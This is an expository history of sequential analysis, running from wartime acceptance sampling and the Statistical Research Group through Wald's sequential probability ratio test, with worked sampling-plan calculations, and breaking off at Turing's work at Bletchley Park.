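# Sequential analysis: its wartime origin, its theory and its use in evaluating AI models

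## What must an acceptance test decide, and what does it risk?

Sequential analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with tests whose length is not fixed in advance. The experimenter examines results as they arrive and follows a rule, written beforehand, for whether to accept, reject or continue testing. Abraham Wald worked out its central method in 1943 at Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, which advised the American armed services on weapons and inspection. The services' trials used up munitions and people's time, and a test that could end early without becoming less reliable would save both. Researchers who evaluate AI models have since adopted the idea, because running a model through thousands of test questions also takes time and money.

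Sequential analysis grew out of the older industrial problem of deciding whether to accept a batch of goods after testing only part of it.

### Why ordnance needs sampling

Testing whether an artillery shell explodes destroys it. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a handbook page from the American standards institute NIST, describes the same problem with bullets. Testing every bullet would leave none to ship, but testing none would let faulty ones reach the battlefield. Acceptance sampling is a compromise in which an inspector tests some of the items and uses the results to decide whether to accept or reject all the rest.

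The vocabulary comes largely from two engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig. Their *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941) defines a "lot" as a collection of pieces from a common source that a producer offers for acceptance at one time. They advise against combining batches that differ in raw materials or manufacturing methods, since such batches probably differ in quality too. The defect rate is the share of pieces that are faulty, so it is 1% if 10 lamps in a lot of 1,000 are too dim. The simplest sampling plan consists of two numbers, the sample size and the acceptance number, which is the largest number of defects in the sample that still lets the lot pass. The inspector must draw the sample at random, not just take shells from the top layer of the crate.

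Such a plan produces a decision, and any estimate is incidental. Dodge and Romig say explicitly that the count of defects is used to choose an action, not to measure the quality of the lot. A test can therefore settle whether to buy the shells without giving a precise estimate of their dud rate.

### Two ways to be wrong

Anyone who judges lots by samples will sometimes be wrong by chance. They may reject a good lot (false rejection), with probability alpha, or accept a bad one (false acceptance), with probability beta. Kiermeier (2008), in *Visualising and Assessing Acceptance Sampling Plans*, uses the industrial names, producer's risk for alpha and consumer's risk for beta. These names show who bears the loss, since the manufacturer loses a good lot when it is rejected and the gun crew gets the duds when a bad lot is accepted. Statisticians also use alpha and beta outside industry. In their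 terms, "this lot is good" is the null hypothesis and "this lot is bad" is the alternative, so alpha is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, and beta is the probability of accepting it when the alternative is true.

The two probabilities are undefined until someone decides which defect rates count as good and which as bad. That is a judgement about cost and use, and so is the acceptable size of the risks. No theorem determines the right values for alpha and beta, but according to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, experience has made 0.05 standard for alpha and 0.10 for beta, with a smaller beta where defects are expensive.

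Beta limits the chance that any particular bad lot is accepted, but a beta of 0.10 does not guarantee that at most a tenth of the accepted lots are bad. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, saw that a buyer would like that guarantee and explained why they could not give it. The share of bad lots among those delivered also depends on how many bad lots the producer submits, which the inspector does not know and which may change. For example, if every lot that arrives is bad, then every accepted lot is bad, however strict the plan.

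A lot can have any defect rate, not just the two that define good and bad. The operating characteristic curve gives the probability of acceptance at each true defect rate. An ideal curve would stay at 100% up to the permitted rate and then drop straight to zero, but only inspecting every item achieves that, and testing shells destroys them, so none would be left to accept. A real curve slopes, and making it steeper takes more trials. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives an example with lots of 500, an alpha of 0.05 and a beta of 0.20. Distinguishing a 5% defect rate from 15% takes a sample of 51, while distinguishing 5% from 8% takes 226, nearly half the lot.

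### A plan for shells

Suppose a lot of shells with 5% duds is good and one with 15% duds is bad, and that alpha may be at most 0.05 and beta at most 0.10. In a fixed-sample test, the inspector decides how many shells to fire before the first shot, and that number must be large enough to meet both limits.

A quick answer treats the proportion of duds in the sample as if it followed the normal, bell-shaped curve. On that curve 5% of the probability lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, and 10% lies more than 1.282 below it. The sample has to be large enough for one cut-off to satisfy both limits:

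$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.05\times0.95}+1.282\sqrt{0.15\times0.85}}{0.15-0.05}\right)^2 \approx 67$$

The matching cut-off is slightly above 6 duds, so the tester fires 67 shells and accepts the lot if 6 or fewer are duds.

Duds come in whole numbers, though, and the normal curve only approximates their distribution. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* has the exact formula for a lot so large that removing the sample hardly changes it. If a fraction $p$ of the shells are duds, the probability that a sample of $n$ contains at most $c$ of them is

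$$P(\text{accept}) = \sum_{d=0}^{c} \frac{n!}{d!\,(n-d)!}\,p^d(1-p)^{n-d}$$

False rejection is 1 minus this quantity at $p = 0.05$, and false acceptance is the quantity itself at $p = 0.15$. For the plans nearest to the limits the formula gives:

| Shells fired | Duds allowed | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 6 | 4.97% | 10.74% |
| 68 | 6 | 5.31% | 9.90% |
| 76 | 7 | 3.60% | 10.01% |
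| 77 | 7 | 3.85% | 9.25% |

The approximate plan of 67 shells keeps alpha within its limit but not beta. Testing 68 shells brings beta within its limit but pushes alpha over. With 7 duds allowed, beta is still slightly too high at 76 shells, and 77 is the smallest sample that meets both limits. The 67-shell plan remains a fair benchmark for other approximate calculations, but an inspector whose contract states both limits needs 77.

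The operating characteristic curve of the 77-shell plan gives an acceptance probability of 96% at a dud rate of 5%, 49% at 10%, 9% at 15% and just under 1% at 20%. A lot with 10% duds is therefore about as likely to be accepted as rejected. The specification allows this because it defines 5% as good and 15% as bad and leaves the rates in between open. If the army cares about lots with 10% duds, it has to move one of its two specified points and test a larger sample.

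### When may the inspector stop?

Suppose the plan allows 7 duds in 77 shells, and the eighth dud turns up at the fortieth shot. The lot has already failed, so firing the remaining 37 shells would waste ammunition. Similarly, once 70 shells have exploded, at most 7 of the 77 can be duds, so the lot has passed. Stopping at either point leaves both error rates unchanged, because for every possible order of duds and sound shells the verdict is the same as the full test's.

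These two stopping points save far more shells on bad lots than on good ones. A lot with 15% duds needs about 52 shells on average instead of 77, but a lot with 5% duds still needs about 73. A decent factory sends mostly good lots, so the inspector usually fires nearly the whole sample.

*The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America*, a historical paper on wartime mathematics, reports that inspectors also felt entitled to stop before the count of failures had reached the limit, when the results so far looked very bad or very good. Stopping early in this way changes the error rates. An inspector might check the first 10 shells, reject the lot if 2 or more are duds, and otherwise test all 77. A good lot produces 2 or more duds in its first 10 shells 8.6% of the time, so this check alone pushes false rejection above the 5% allowed for the entire test, even before counting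 lots rejected after more shells are tested. Another inspector might accept the lot if the first 10 shells all explode. A bad lot, with 15% duds, passes that check 19.7% of the time, about twice the permitted rate of false acceptance. Each further check of this kind adds another opportunity for error.

Still, the inspectors had a point. If 7 of the first 10 shells are duds, the plan does not yet reject the lot, because it allows up to 7. A lot with 5% duds would give a result that bad less than once in ten million times, so it would be silly to keep firing. But other early results only look conclusive, and a fixed-sample plan cannot distinguish them from those that are, because its error rates assume that nobody acts on the count before it settles the verdict. The inspector needs a stopping rule, which is set in advance and specifies after each result or batch whether to stop and what to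 conclude, with error rates that account for early stops.

### Sampling twice, and then many times

Dodge and Romig described a modest rule of this kind in 1929. Most of their article concerns single sampling, but a few sentences explain that an inspector may take a second sample if the first one fails, or a third and a fourth, which somewhat lowers the average amount of inspection. They published their tables for double sampling in 1941. Armitage's encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis* treats the double scheme as an important precursor of the modern theory, and it is the usual candidate for the first formal plan in which sample size depends on the results.

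Double sampling uses two acceptance numbers. The inspector takes a first sample and accepts the lot if the number of defects does not exceed the lower number, or rejects it if the defects exceed the higher number. Otherwise, the inspector takes a second sample and accepts the lot only if the total defects from both samples do not exceed the higher number.

The lot gets two chances to pass, but unlike the glancing inspector, Dodge and Romig chose the sample sizes so that the two chances together stayed within the consumer's risk they had set out to allow. They work through a case with acceptance numbers 1 and 7 and a lot of 1,000 pieces that is just bad enough to count as bad. Such a lot passes on the first sample with probability 0.058 and on the second with probability 0.042. The total is 0.10, which is all the risk they allowed.

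In the most useful part of Dodge and Romig's tables, double sampling generally saves more than 10% compared with single sampling and can save up to 50%. The saving is largest for big lots of high quality. However, someone must interrupt the work, fetch another random sample and keep track of where each lot stands. In 1929 Dodge and Romig had judged that this extra work generally made more than two samples uneconomical. In the later paper they also noted that people like a plan that offers a second chance, particularly after a narrow failure.

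Dodge and Romig's tables have a serious limitation for shells. When a Bell System lot failed its sample, the company inspected the whole lot and corrected or replaced every defective piece, so a false rejection meant extra labour but no lost telephones. The tables therefore fix the consumer's risk at 0.10 and minimise total inspection at the factory's usual quality, without setting a separate limit on the producer's risk. Test firing destroys a shell, so the rest of a failed lot cannot be inspected that way and then used. Ordnance testing therefore needed explicit limits on both errors. NIST traces acceptance sampling to the American military's testing of bullets in the Second World War, but ordnance was a later application. Dodge and Romig date their first inspection plans to 1924 and describe extensive use within the Bell System.

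Double sampling can reduce the average number of items tested and also lower the risk of rejecting a good lot. *Attribute Sampling Plans* compares two plans for lots of 1,000, in which 1% defective is good and 5% is bad. The single plan tests 134 items and accepts the lot if at most 3 are defective. The double plan first tests 88 items, accepting the lot if 0 or 1 are defective and rejecting it if 4 or more are. If 2 or 3 are defective, it tests another 88 and accepts the lot if the total is at most 4. Both plans have a false acceptance rate just under 8%, but the double plan lowers false rejection from 3.4% to 1.9%. It tests about 106 items on average for a good lot and 113 for a bad one, although a lot that needs the second sample takes 176 tests, more than the single plan's 134.

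With two samples, the inspector has only one chance to stop early. In 1943 Walter Bartky extended the scheme to many stages, which he called multiple sampling. One such plan in *Attribute Sampling Plans* protects about as well as the two just described but tests items in groups of 46, up to a maximum of six groups. After the first group, a lot with no defects passes and a lot with 3 or more fails. The limits rise as more groups are tested, and after the sixth the inspector must accept or reject the lot. This plan requires fewer items on average than the double plan. According to Armitage, Bartky's procedure was very closely related to a particular case of the general theory that Wald was developing at the same time.

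## How were the American wartime statistics groups organised?

The Statistical Research Group (SRG), where Wald worked, was one of several university groups that a civilian agency in Washington paid to answer questions from the army, the navy and the engineers who designed their weapons.

### A civilian chain of command

President Roosevelt set up the National Defense Research Committee in June 1940 at the urging of Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution. According to *Improbable Warriors* (Williams, 2003), Bush believed that science had advanced so far since the First World War that military leaders no longer had a good grasp of what it could do for them. He wanted scientists to learn what the services needed and then advise them on what was possible. A year later the committee became part of the larger Office of Scientific Research and Development, which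 Bush directed.

Roosevelt appointed no mathematicians to the original National Defense Research Committee (NDRC). The committee admits in its final report (NDRC, 1946) that it had been operating for more than a year before anyone recognised the need for a separate mathematical division. The Applied Mathematics Panel (AMP) followed at the end of 1942. Its chief was Warren Weaver, a mathematician who continued to run the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences programme while he led the panel. Earlier in the war he had led the committee's work on fire control, the engineering of aiming guns and timing their fire.

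The Applied Mathematics Panel examined requests, found people who could deal with them and supervised the contracts under which universities did most of the mathematics. The Office of Scientific Research and Development paid for the contracts, and its director had to approve each one. By the end of the war, several hundred mathematicians were working for the panel in groups at eleven universities.

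A request could come from the army, the navy, an allied government or another division of the committee. From August 1943 it usually went through Mina Rees, a mathematician from Hunter College in New York who was Weaver's executive assistant and one of the panel's technical aides. In Williams's account, Rees gathered the background and took the problem to a small committee of eminent mathematicians, which met every week. They restated the problem in mathematical terms and asked whether anyone with the right speciality was free. If so, Rees helped to choose the group, and the technical aides then carried questions and explanations between the group and the officers.

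Some mathematicians needed persuading to take panel contracts, which meant solving other people's problems. Rees found in the early days that they disliked giving up the freedom to choose their own research. The panel still undertook 194 formal studies, almost half of which began as direct requests from the armed services. That count excludes informal consulting, which Weaver thought turned out to be much more important than anyone expected.

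### Columbia, Princeton and Berkeley

The panel's statistical work covered the accuracy of bombing, methods for inspection and research, tables of the effects of naval gunfire, and various smaller problems. The SRG at Columbia did the work on inspection, among other things. Columbia also housed a separate AMP group on fire control, which the Harvard mathematician Hassler Whitney joined (McCleary, 2020).

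Samuel Wilks, who led the statisticians at Princeton, also sat on the weekly committee and helped edit the panel's final reports. Princeton took over the naval gunfire tables under a direct contract with the navy and was assigned to combine the results of a large project on the B-29 bomber. At Berkeley, Jerzy Neyman's group worked on bombing problems. One of his statisticians, Elizabeth Scott, later chaired the university's statistics department.

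Bombing problems show why such work took whole groups of people. According to the National Defense Research Committee report, the probabilities for a single bomb aimed at a rectangular target are easy to derive. But most attempts at an exact solution fail for a string of only three bombs, dropped one after another. The bombs share an aiming error, so if one misses, the others are more likely to miss. The analyst therefore cannot multiply their separate chances. The panel's researchers instead combined formulas with physical models and statistical experiments.

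### Inside the SRG

The SRG was older than the panel that later supported it. In the summer of 1942, Weaver asked Harold Hotelling, a statistician and economist at Columbia, to help him recruit a team. The historian William Thomas writes in *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America* that Hotelling recommended two of his former students: W. Allen Wallis, who taught at Stanford, and Jacob Wolfowitz, who taught in New York's public schools. The book chapter *The Statistical Research Group of World War II* instead places the telegram to Wallis in the spring.

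Earlier in 1942, Wallis had written to Washington to offer his services and those of several Stanford statisticians. W. Edwards Deming of the Census Bureau had replied with a proposal for courses in quality control for engineers. Wallis became director of research at Columbia, with about 18 researchers. They included the economists Milton Friedman and George Stigler, the statistician Leonard Savage, and Wald, who had found a position at Columbia after losing his academic post in Austria because he was Jewish.

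About 30 young women, mostly mathematics graduates of Hunter or Vassar, did the SRG's computing. When there was little urgent work, they calculated general statistical tables, some of which the group later published. These details come from Wallis's 1980 memoir, which Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) quotes at length. Wallis also remembered the group as thrifty. Decades later, one senior member still resented that the administrative assistant had told him to write equations on both sides of the paper.

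The questions varied widely. Officers wanted to know how to mix the types of ammunition in an aircraft's machine guns, and at what height an artillery shell should burst above troops. Others brought data on stored food, heat-resistant alloys, clothing and the spread of mustard gas. Few of the staff can have been experts in these subjects. They could contribute a way of reasoning about uncertain measurements, but for everything else they depended on the people who had brought the questions.

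Answers went back as reports or memoranda and normally addressed only the question asked. The services made the military decisions, and Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, understands Wallis to mean that the SRG almost never advised them on how to apply its findings.

The work was secret. Panel staff wore badges with the vague description "Mathematical Studies relating to Warfare", and the panel's report on bombing was still classified Confidential when it went to press in 1946. Grace Hopper, a programmer at the navy's computing laboratory at Harvard, to which Rees also sent work, recalled that people there did not ask about a colleague's problem unless they needed to know. Such rules could easily have led two groups to solve the same problem, so Rees had to keep track of every project in the services and the research agency that might involve mathematics.

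Wald was formally an enemy alien. In *How Not to Be Wrong* (2014), Jordan Ellenberg repeats an office joke that the secretaries had to pull each sheet away from Wald as soon as he finished writing on it, because he had no clearance to read his own reports. The joke is weak evidence of the office's actual rules.

### Eight guns or four?

The SRG's first task came from Britain. L. B. C. Cunningham, a ballistics instructor who led the Air Warfare Analysis Section of the Ministry of Aircraft Production, had developed a mathematical theory of air combat. Ordinary weapons tests measured a gun's accuracy, rate of fire and damage, but they could not show which of two guns was better if one fired faster and the other did more damage with each hit. Cunningham's theory combined these measurements with assumptions about tactics and about what a hit does to an aircraft to calculate who would probably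 win when both sides were shooting.

Weaver admired the theory and kept showing Cunningham's papers to American officers. By his own account, they asked him "in self defense" to have someone put the papers into less formidable mathematics. Wallis and Wolfowitz began with that job, then applied the theory to whether a fighter attacking a bomber from behind should carry eight .50-calibre machine guns or four 20 mm cannon.

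The researchers started by listing everything they needed to know to answer, including the accuracy of the guns, the bomber's own armament and how vulnerable each aircraft was. Nobody had reliable figures for many items, so they talked with experienced officers until everyone agreed on a range that almost certainly contained the true value. Then they calculated the outcome of the duel under different assumptions to see whether the uncertainty changed the choice.

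The result depended on the assumption about vulnerability. The eight machine guns came out ahead under four of the five assumptions they tried, but under the fifth, the four cannon had a 20% advantage in securing a favourable outcome.

For example, suppose the eight machine guns land three times as many hits as the four cannon in the same attack. The machine guns are the better choice if a cannon shell is twice as likely as a machine-gun bullet to bring down the bomber, but the cannon are better if it is five times as likely. Firing at targets on a range would help to establish the number of hits, but it would not show what a hit does to a bomber.

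The machine guns came out ahead under four of the five assumptions, but the fifth might have been the true one, so Weaver called the study "necessarily inconclusive". He still thought it useful, because it had shown what information a conclusive answer would need and had supplied the method for using it. More generally, according to one of the SRG's reports on the theory, the mathematics could help experimenters get "the most information with the least experimenting" when aircraft, pilots and time were scarce.

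### The aircraft that did not return

Wald's most famous work outside sequential analysis was also about aircraft vulnerability. The damage data came only from aircraft that had returned from combat, so it left out those that had suffered the worst hits. Wald wrote a series of memoranda on how to correct for this.

Casselman explains the method with an example in which 400 aircraft go out and 380 return. Of those that return, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, 4 have three, 2 have four and 2 have five. Assume that enemy fire caused all 20 losses, and that an aircraft survives each hit with the same probability $q$. An aircraft then survives two hits with probability $q^2$, three with $q^3$, and so on. If the bullets had been harmless, all 80 aircraft that were hit would have come back, and the 20 that returned with two hits would have been $20/q^2$. Adding up the groups gives

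$$\frac{32}{q}+\frac{20}{q^2}+\frac{4}{q^3}+\frac{2}{q^4}+\frac{2}{q^5}=80$$

The solution is $q \approx 0.85$, so roughly one hit in seven brought an aircraft down. Wald then found limits for the case where each hit is more dangerous than the last. One of the eight surviving memoranda extends the approach to different parts of the aircraft.

Casselman found very little evidence for the popular story in which officers want to add armour where returning aircraft have the most holes, and Wald persuades them to protect the engines, which have few. Wald's memoranda are technical and contain no recommendations about armour. However, Wallis wrote in 1980 that the military "was inclined to provide protection" for the parts with the most hits, and that Wald had good evidence for assuming that hits fell evenly over the aircraft. Under that assumption, a part with few holes on the returning aircraft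 is probably one where hits are deadly. The reasoning in the story is therefore Wald's.

Wald's memoranda survived by luck. Wallis came across a box of old SRG papers when he moved house, and Phil DePoy, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, decided that only Wald's were worth keeping. The centre published them as Wald (1980), with a note that analysts had since used the method on data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

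### The B-29 project

The AMP learned the most about the limits of its influence from a project with the contract name AC-92, which was to evaluate possible tactics for the B-29. The B-29 was a new bomber with remarkable speed and range. The Army Air Forces had rushed it through design and production and had no established doctrine for using it in combat.

Weaver wanted to study all parts of the problem at once. Crews flew experimental missions near Alamogordo in New Mexico. In Pasadena, researchers built model bombers with lamps in place of guns and measured the light with photocells, to see how much fire different formations could direct at an attacker. The plan also included tests of the aircraft's aiming system, studies of gunners' perception and reaction times, and work on the bomber's vulnerability. Princeton was to combine the results in a general analysis of how effective the bombing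 would be.

Weaver wanted the analysis done alongside the tests because, as in the comparison of guns, it would show which measurements mattered and how one test should take account of another. For instance, a formation that concentrates its defensive fire well may be harder to fly or bomb less accurately. A commander cannot learn from a flight test of one feature how to trade it against the others.

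The leaders of the Air Forces cared about the flights in New Mexico and eventually supported the models in Pasadena, but they were less enthusiastic about the other parts of the work. Weaver wrote at the end of the war that they had been "totally (and in most cases emphatically) uninterested" in the Princeton studies.

This is Weaver's side of the quarrel, and he was disappointed when he wrote it. The officers may have had good reasons to prefer results they could use immediately to a general theory of bombing. His account does establish that the panel could not make its client want an analysis, even one its own chief considered essential. In the same report he imagined a machine that a commander could feed with all the relevant facts and assumptions to compare the consequences of his choices. He meant it to illustrate what analysis could do, since the comparison would have to be made "either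 by analysis, or magic, or blind guess".

### What made the groups useful?

The participants had no doubt that the groups were useful. Wallis wrote that the SRG must have been the most extraordinary group of statisticians ever organised, in both number and quality. A column from the Institute of Mathematical Statistics quotes similar enthusiasm from F. J. Anscombe, who had worked in a British counterpart. Bush and James Conant, the chairman of the National Defense Research Committee, called the AMP's results invaluable in every phase of warfare, but they had run the organisation themselves. Weaver was more careful, writing that the panel had started too late for a fully definitive trial of this way of organising mathematicians.

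Some of the individual studies provide better evidence. The navy once asked how to spread its torpedoes against Japanese ships when it had good photographs of the ships but didn't know how fast they could sail or turn. Lord Kelvin had shown in 1887 how to calculate a ship's speed from the pattern of its bow waves. Mathematicians at New York University extended his result from ships on a straight course to ships in a turn, and a trial with a new destroyer off the coast of Maine agreed closely with their calculations. Rees believed that such successes won the services over.

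Contact with officers mattered at least as much as mathematical skill. In the gun study, officers supplied ranges for quantities that nobody had measured, and without those ranges the calculation would have had little to do with combat. It also mattered that the officers wanted an answer. The Princeton analysts were capable and had a serious problem to work on, but nobody was looking to them for results.

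The panel chose problems to which it could contribute in time. It asked whether data existed, whether suitable people were free and whether the result could affect a decision. Weaver had applied the same standard when he ran fire control, declining to renew a contract with Norbert Wiener, one of the country's best-known mathematicians, because the work did not seem practical enough. Thomas suggests that the panel treated the choice of projects much as it treated the problems themselves, as a matter of using scarce resources well, though it never made that choice by explicit calculation. His argument fits the record, but the panel was also responding to demand, since almost half the studies came directly from the services.

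Its staff also accepted rough answers. Edwin Paxson, a mathematician who advised the proving ground at Eglin Field in Florida, complained to Weaver in 1944 that the panel was neglecting a certain gunsight. He argued that many "stop-gap problems" lay between urgent problems at the front and long-term research, and that for these an imperfect method was still far better than nothing. Weaver replied that the panel's leaders had been preaching the same philosophy for a year or more, and he hired Paxson that summer.

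The panel's statisticians later wrote that deadlines had often forced them to look for stop-gap solutions, and that new work usually arrived before they could tidy up the old. Many of their approximations were used for one decision and not developed further. But the SRG turned the navy's question about when an inspector may stop testing into a general theory during the war.

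## How did the sequential test come about?

Historians know this story mainly from two of the people in it. Wallis, the SRG's director of research, described it in a long letter in 1950, which he printed in his 1980 memoir. Friedman retold it in *Two Lucky People*, the memoir he published with his wife Rose in 1998. The two accounts agree, but Friedman's is only partly independent because he quotes Wallis at the decisive point. Wallis was writing seven years after the events, about an idea that was partly his own.

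### A captain's complaint

The navy had two projectile designs, A and B, and wanted to know which was better. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, an online economics lecture, reprints Friedman's description of the problem. The navy fired the designs in pairs and scored each pair 1 if A performed better and 0 if B did. The standard advice was to fix the number of firings, say 1,000, and two percentages, say 53% and 47%. If A won more than 53% of the firings, the navy could regard A as superior. If A won fewer than 47%, it could regard B as superior. Any result in between left the question open.

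With these numbers, the test has about a 5.4% chance of wrongly picking a winner if the designs are equally good. If A wins 55% of firings in the long run, the test has about an 89% chance of picking A.

Wallis discussed a problem of this kind with a naval officer, who objected that such a test could be wasteful. According to Wallis, the officer said that a "wise and seasoned ordnance officer" on the spot would see after a few thousand rounds, or even a few hundred, that there was no need to finish, because the new method was obviously worse, or obviously better than anyone had hoped. The naval officer asked whether there could be a mechanical rule for ending a test early. Friedman's figure of 1,000 firings must be a simplified illustration, since the test the naval officer described would run to more than a few thousand rounds.

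Retellings differ on who the officer was. Conversable Economist calls him a general, a rank the navy does not have. Friedman identifies him as Navy Captain Garret L. Schuyler. Some later versions spell the surname Schyler, and QuantEcon gives his initials as G. S. in another passage. Friedman's version is more credible because he worked on the problem himself and the client was the navy. Thomas's *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America* also traces the question to the navy.

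Thomas, however, presents it as a question about inspecting production lots, while Friedman says explicitly that it concerned two competing designs. The mathematics is much the same, because both problems produce a string of yes-or-no results. But Friedman's version fits the captain's remark better, because an officer may be pleasantly surprised by a new design but wouldn't hope for that from a routine lot of shells.

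### Making early stopping pay

Schuyler would not have been satisfied with a rule that stops the test only once the remaining trials cannot change the result. In the test of 1,000 firings, A is certain to pass once it has won 531. Even if A wins 60% of the time, it needs about 885 firings to win that many.

Statisticians had chosen the standard test because it was the best one for a sample of a predetermined size, yet even this test improved when the tester could stop early. Wallis reasoned that a test designed for early stopping might be much better. It could be slightly worse than the standard test when it ran to full length and still be better overall if it usually stopped well before then.

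Adding one early check to the navy's test would make it slightly less likely to detect a small advantage but much shorter when the advantage is large. Suppose the navy also looks at the results after 500 firings and stops if either design has won more than 57% of them. If the designs are equal, this check adds at most 0.15 percentage points to the 5.4% risk of naming a false winner. Requiring 532 wins at the end instead of 531 more than offsets that increase, but it lowers the chance of recognising A as better when A wins 55% of the time by about one percentage point. If A wins 60% of the time, the check ends the test at 500 firings in nine cases out of ten, and the average length falls from about 885 firings to about 550.

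Friedman joined the SRG in 1943, and he and Wallis worked on the idea together. They made some progress on the trade-off between sample size and a test's ability to detect a difference. Hotelling also made important contributions to formulating the problem, according to QuantEcon, which draws on Wallis's memoir. But Wallis and Friedman did not find the test they were looking for, and they thought the armed services might need it soon.

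Wallis and Friedman talked over what to do while walking down Morningside Drive from the office to their apartment. Friedman said the idea was quite possibly bigger than any either of them would have again. He was fairly confident that he could work it out, but Wallis suspected that the mathematics would be beyond him. They accepted that if they gave the idea away, they could not expect much credit and might get none. They decided to give it to Wald, who knew more mathematical statistics. This took some arranging because the SRG regarded Wald's time as "too valuable to be wasted".

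### Wald changes his mind

At their first meeting Wald was unenthusiastic and would not commit himself. He telephoned the next day to say that the idea was logical and worth investigating, though he expected nothing to come of it. He suspected that sequential tests might exist but would be less powerful than the existing ones. On the second day he telephoned again to say that such tests did exist and were more powerful, and that he could tell Wallis and Friedman how to make them.

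Wald's hunch was reasonable because of a theorem by Neyman and the British statistician Egon Pearson about tests that decide between two fully specified hypotheses from a fixed number of observations. One such test calculates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results under the alternative divided by their probability under the null hypothesis, and rejects the null hypothesis if the ratio is large enough. They proved that no other test with the same alpha and number of observations has greater power, which is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when the alternative is true, or 1 minus beta.

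But the theorem compares only tests that fix the number of observations in advance. A sequential test can use few observations when the case is clear and many when it is doubtful, so it can make fewer errors than a fixed-sample test while using the same number of observations on average. Wald kept Neyman and Pearson's ratio and used it to decide when to stop as well as what to conclude. His sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) continues until the ratio crosses an upper or a lower limit.

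Wald was unusually well prepared for this. In 1939 he had published a general theory of statistical decisions that covered both estimation and testing, though only for single samples. Harold Freeman, who learned sequential analysis from Wald and wrote the SRG's report on its applications, thought Wald had a gift for stating broad problems precisely and the mathematics to deal with them. Freeman's encyclopedia entry, *Abraham Wald* (2008), described him as a mathematician at heart with no serious interest in intuitive justification.

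### From restricted report to textbook

The SRG submitted Wald's theory to the AMP in September 1943, under the title *Sequential Analysis of Statistical Data: Theory*, so the handover on Morningside Drive and Wald's solution both date from the first nine months of that year. Freeman remembered the report as Wald's "green book". He was surprised that its opening part was full of intuitive arguments and approximate formulas for the risks of error, many of them Wald's own. Wald then turned abruptly to the difficult mathematics.

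The last two wartime documents were Wald's memorandum of April 1944, on how to derive the operating characteristic curve of any SPRT, and Freeman's volume on applications, which followed in July. Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) lists both in its references, together with his article *On cumulative sums of random variables*. That article was published openly in 1944, so part of the mathematics was in print while the SRG's reports were still restricted.

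The full theory became public in June 1945, when the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics* printed Wald's 70-page paper. The Office of Scientific Research and Development reissued it as one of its own reports, and the American government's catalogue entry for the reissue carries the note "No longer restricted". Freeman recalled that the government kept the contents of the green book classified until after the war, but the theory itself was published slightly earlier, before Japan surrendered.

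Columbia University Press published the volume on applications in 1945, and Tukey (1947) reviewed it for the *Annals*. Wald's textbook, *Sequential Analysis*, came out in 1947, and Freeman found it surprisingly easy to read and less formal than Wald's work on decisions. The AMP also quickly made its other work on inspection public. By the time the National Defense Research Committee printed its final report in 1946, the panel was preparing two monographs on sampling inspection and statistical technique.

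Secrecy thus held back the full theory for 21 months. The delay mattered most to statisticians outside war work, who could not check, extend or teach Wald's proofs. Wald taught the contents of the green book in a course whose only student was Freeman. The reports still reached allies, since one of the British reports Wald cites is about his test.

It is harder to show that secrecy made anyone repeat the work. Klein (2007), in *Rules of Action*, gives a possible case. In 1944 Massé, who worked for a French electricity company, was developing rules for managing a reserve stock under uncertainty. Klein considers his approach conceptually similar to Wald's, though Massé knew nothing of Wald's work. But German forces occupied much of France for most of that year, so Massé might not have seen Wald's work even if it had been unclassified.

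### Who got the credit inside the SRG?

Wallis claimed limited credit for himself and Friedman. By his account, they had the idea that a test built to stop early could beat the best fixed-sample test. Wald then showed that such tests exist and are more powerful, and worked out how to construct them. This division seems fair. Schuyler had noticed the waste, but he asked only for a rule to shorten an existing test, and Wallis and Friedman turned his request into the question of what the best possible test would be.

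Later writers have shared out the credit less evenly. Freeman's entry on Wald mentions Bartky and Barnard as others who had pursued the idea, but leaves out Schuyler and Friedman and names Wallis only as the SRG's director of research. Conversable Economist traces the roots of the idea to Schuyler. QuantEcon's title says the problem stumped Friedman, although the lecture itself says only that he and Wallis did not completely solve it. Wallis and Friedman had agreed on their walk that they could do nothing about the credit if it disappointed them.

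Wald, too, took an active interest in how others handled his work, though he disliked the occasional controversies in what Freeman describes as the SRG's "hyperactive and hypersensitive" wartime atmosphere. The way the reports were credited allowed for such sensitivity. The government's catalogue lists the Statistical Research Group's *Sequential analysis of statistical data, applications* under the names of institutions, with no individual author. Wald supplied the names in his 1945 paper, crediting the theory to himself and the applications to Freeman.

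### Barnard at the Ministry of Supply

George Barnard reached a similar idea in Britain during the war. He led SR17, a statistical group at the Ministry of Supply whose work the Institute of Mathematical Statistics column also mentions. In 1945 Wald cited Barnard's report for the ministry, *Economy in Sampling with Reference to Engineering Experimentation*. Barnard published on the subject in 1946.

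According to Freeman, several people had seen that analysing data as they arrive is efficient, and had partly expressed this idea mathematically. He names Barnard and, before him, Bartky, who had devised multiple sampling. Freeman judged that Wald was the first to state the general problem mathematically and solve it. Wald's solution covered much more than inspection plans for counting defects. It included a test for any two fully specified hypotheses, along with the test's operating characteristic curve and its average sample number, the expected number of trials before the test stops.

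Freeman was Wald's pupil and collaborator, so his verdict needs independent support, and the titles of the British reports provide a little. Barnard's report is number 7 in the ministry's series. In number 19, C. M. Stockman looks for an approximate operating characteristic curve for "a Wald Sequential Probability Ratio Test" when each result is a success or a failure. Barnard's colleagues had evidently taken up Wald's test, under Wald's name, before the theory was public. This suggests that Wald's test offered something their own work did not, though it does not show how far Barnard had got by himself.

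### Scoring evidence at Bletchley Park

The mathematician Alan Turing had used a sequential test before either of them. He worked at Bletchley Park, the centre of British codebreaking, where he led the attack on the German navy's version of the Enigma cipher machine. I. J. Good, his main statistical assistant in 1941, described the method in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (Good, 1979) and dated Turing's statistical ideas to 1940 or 1941. *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023) adds much of the background from declassified documents.

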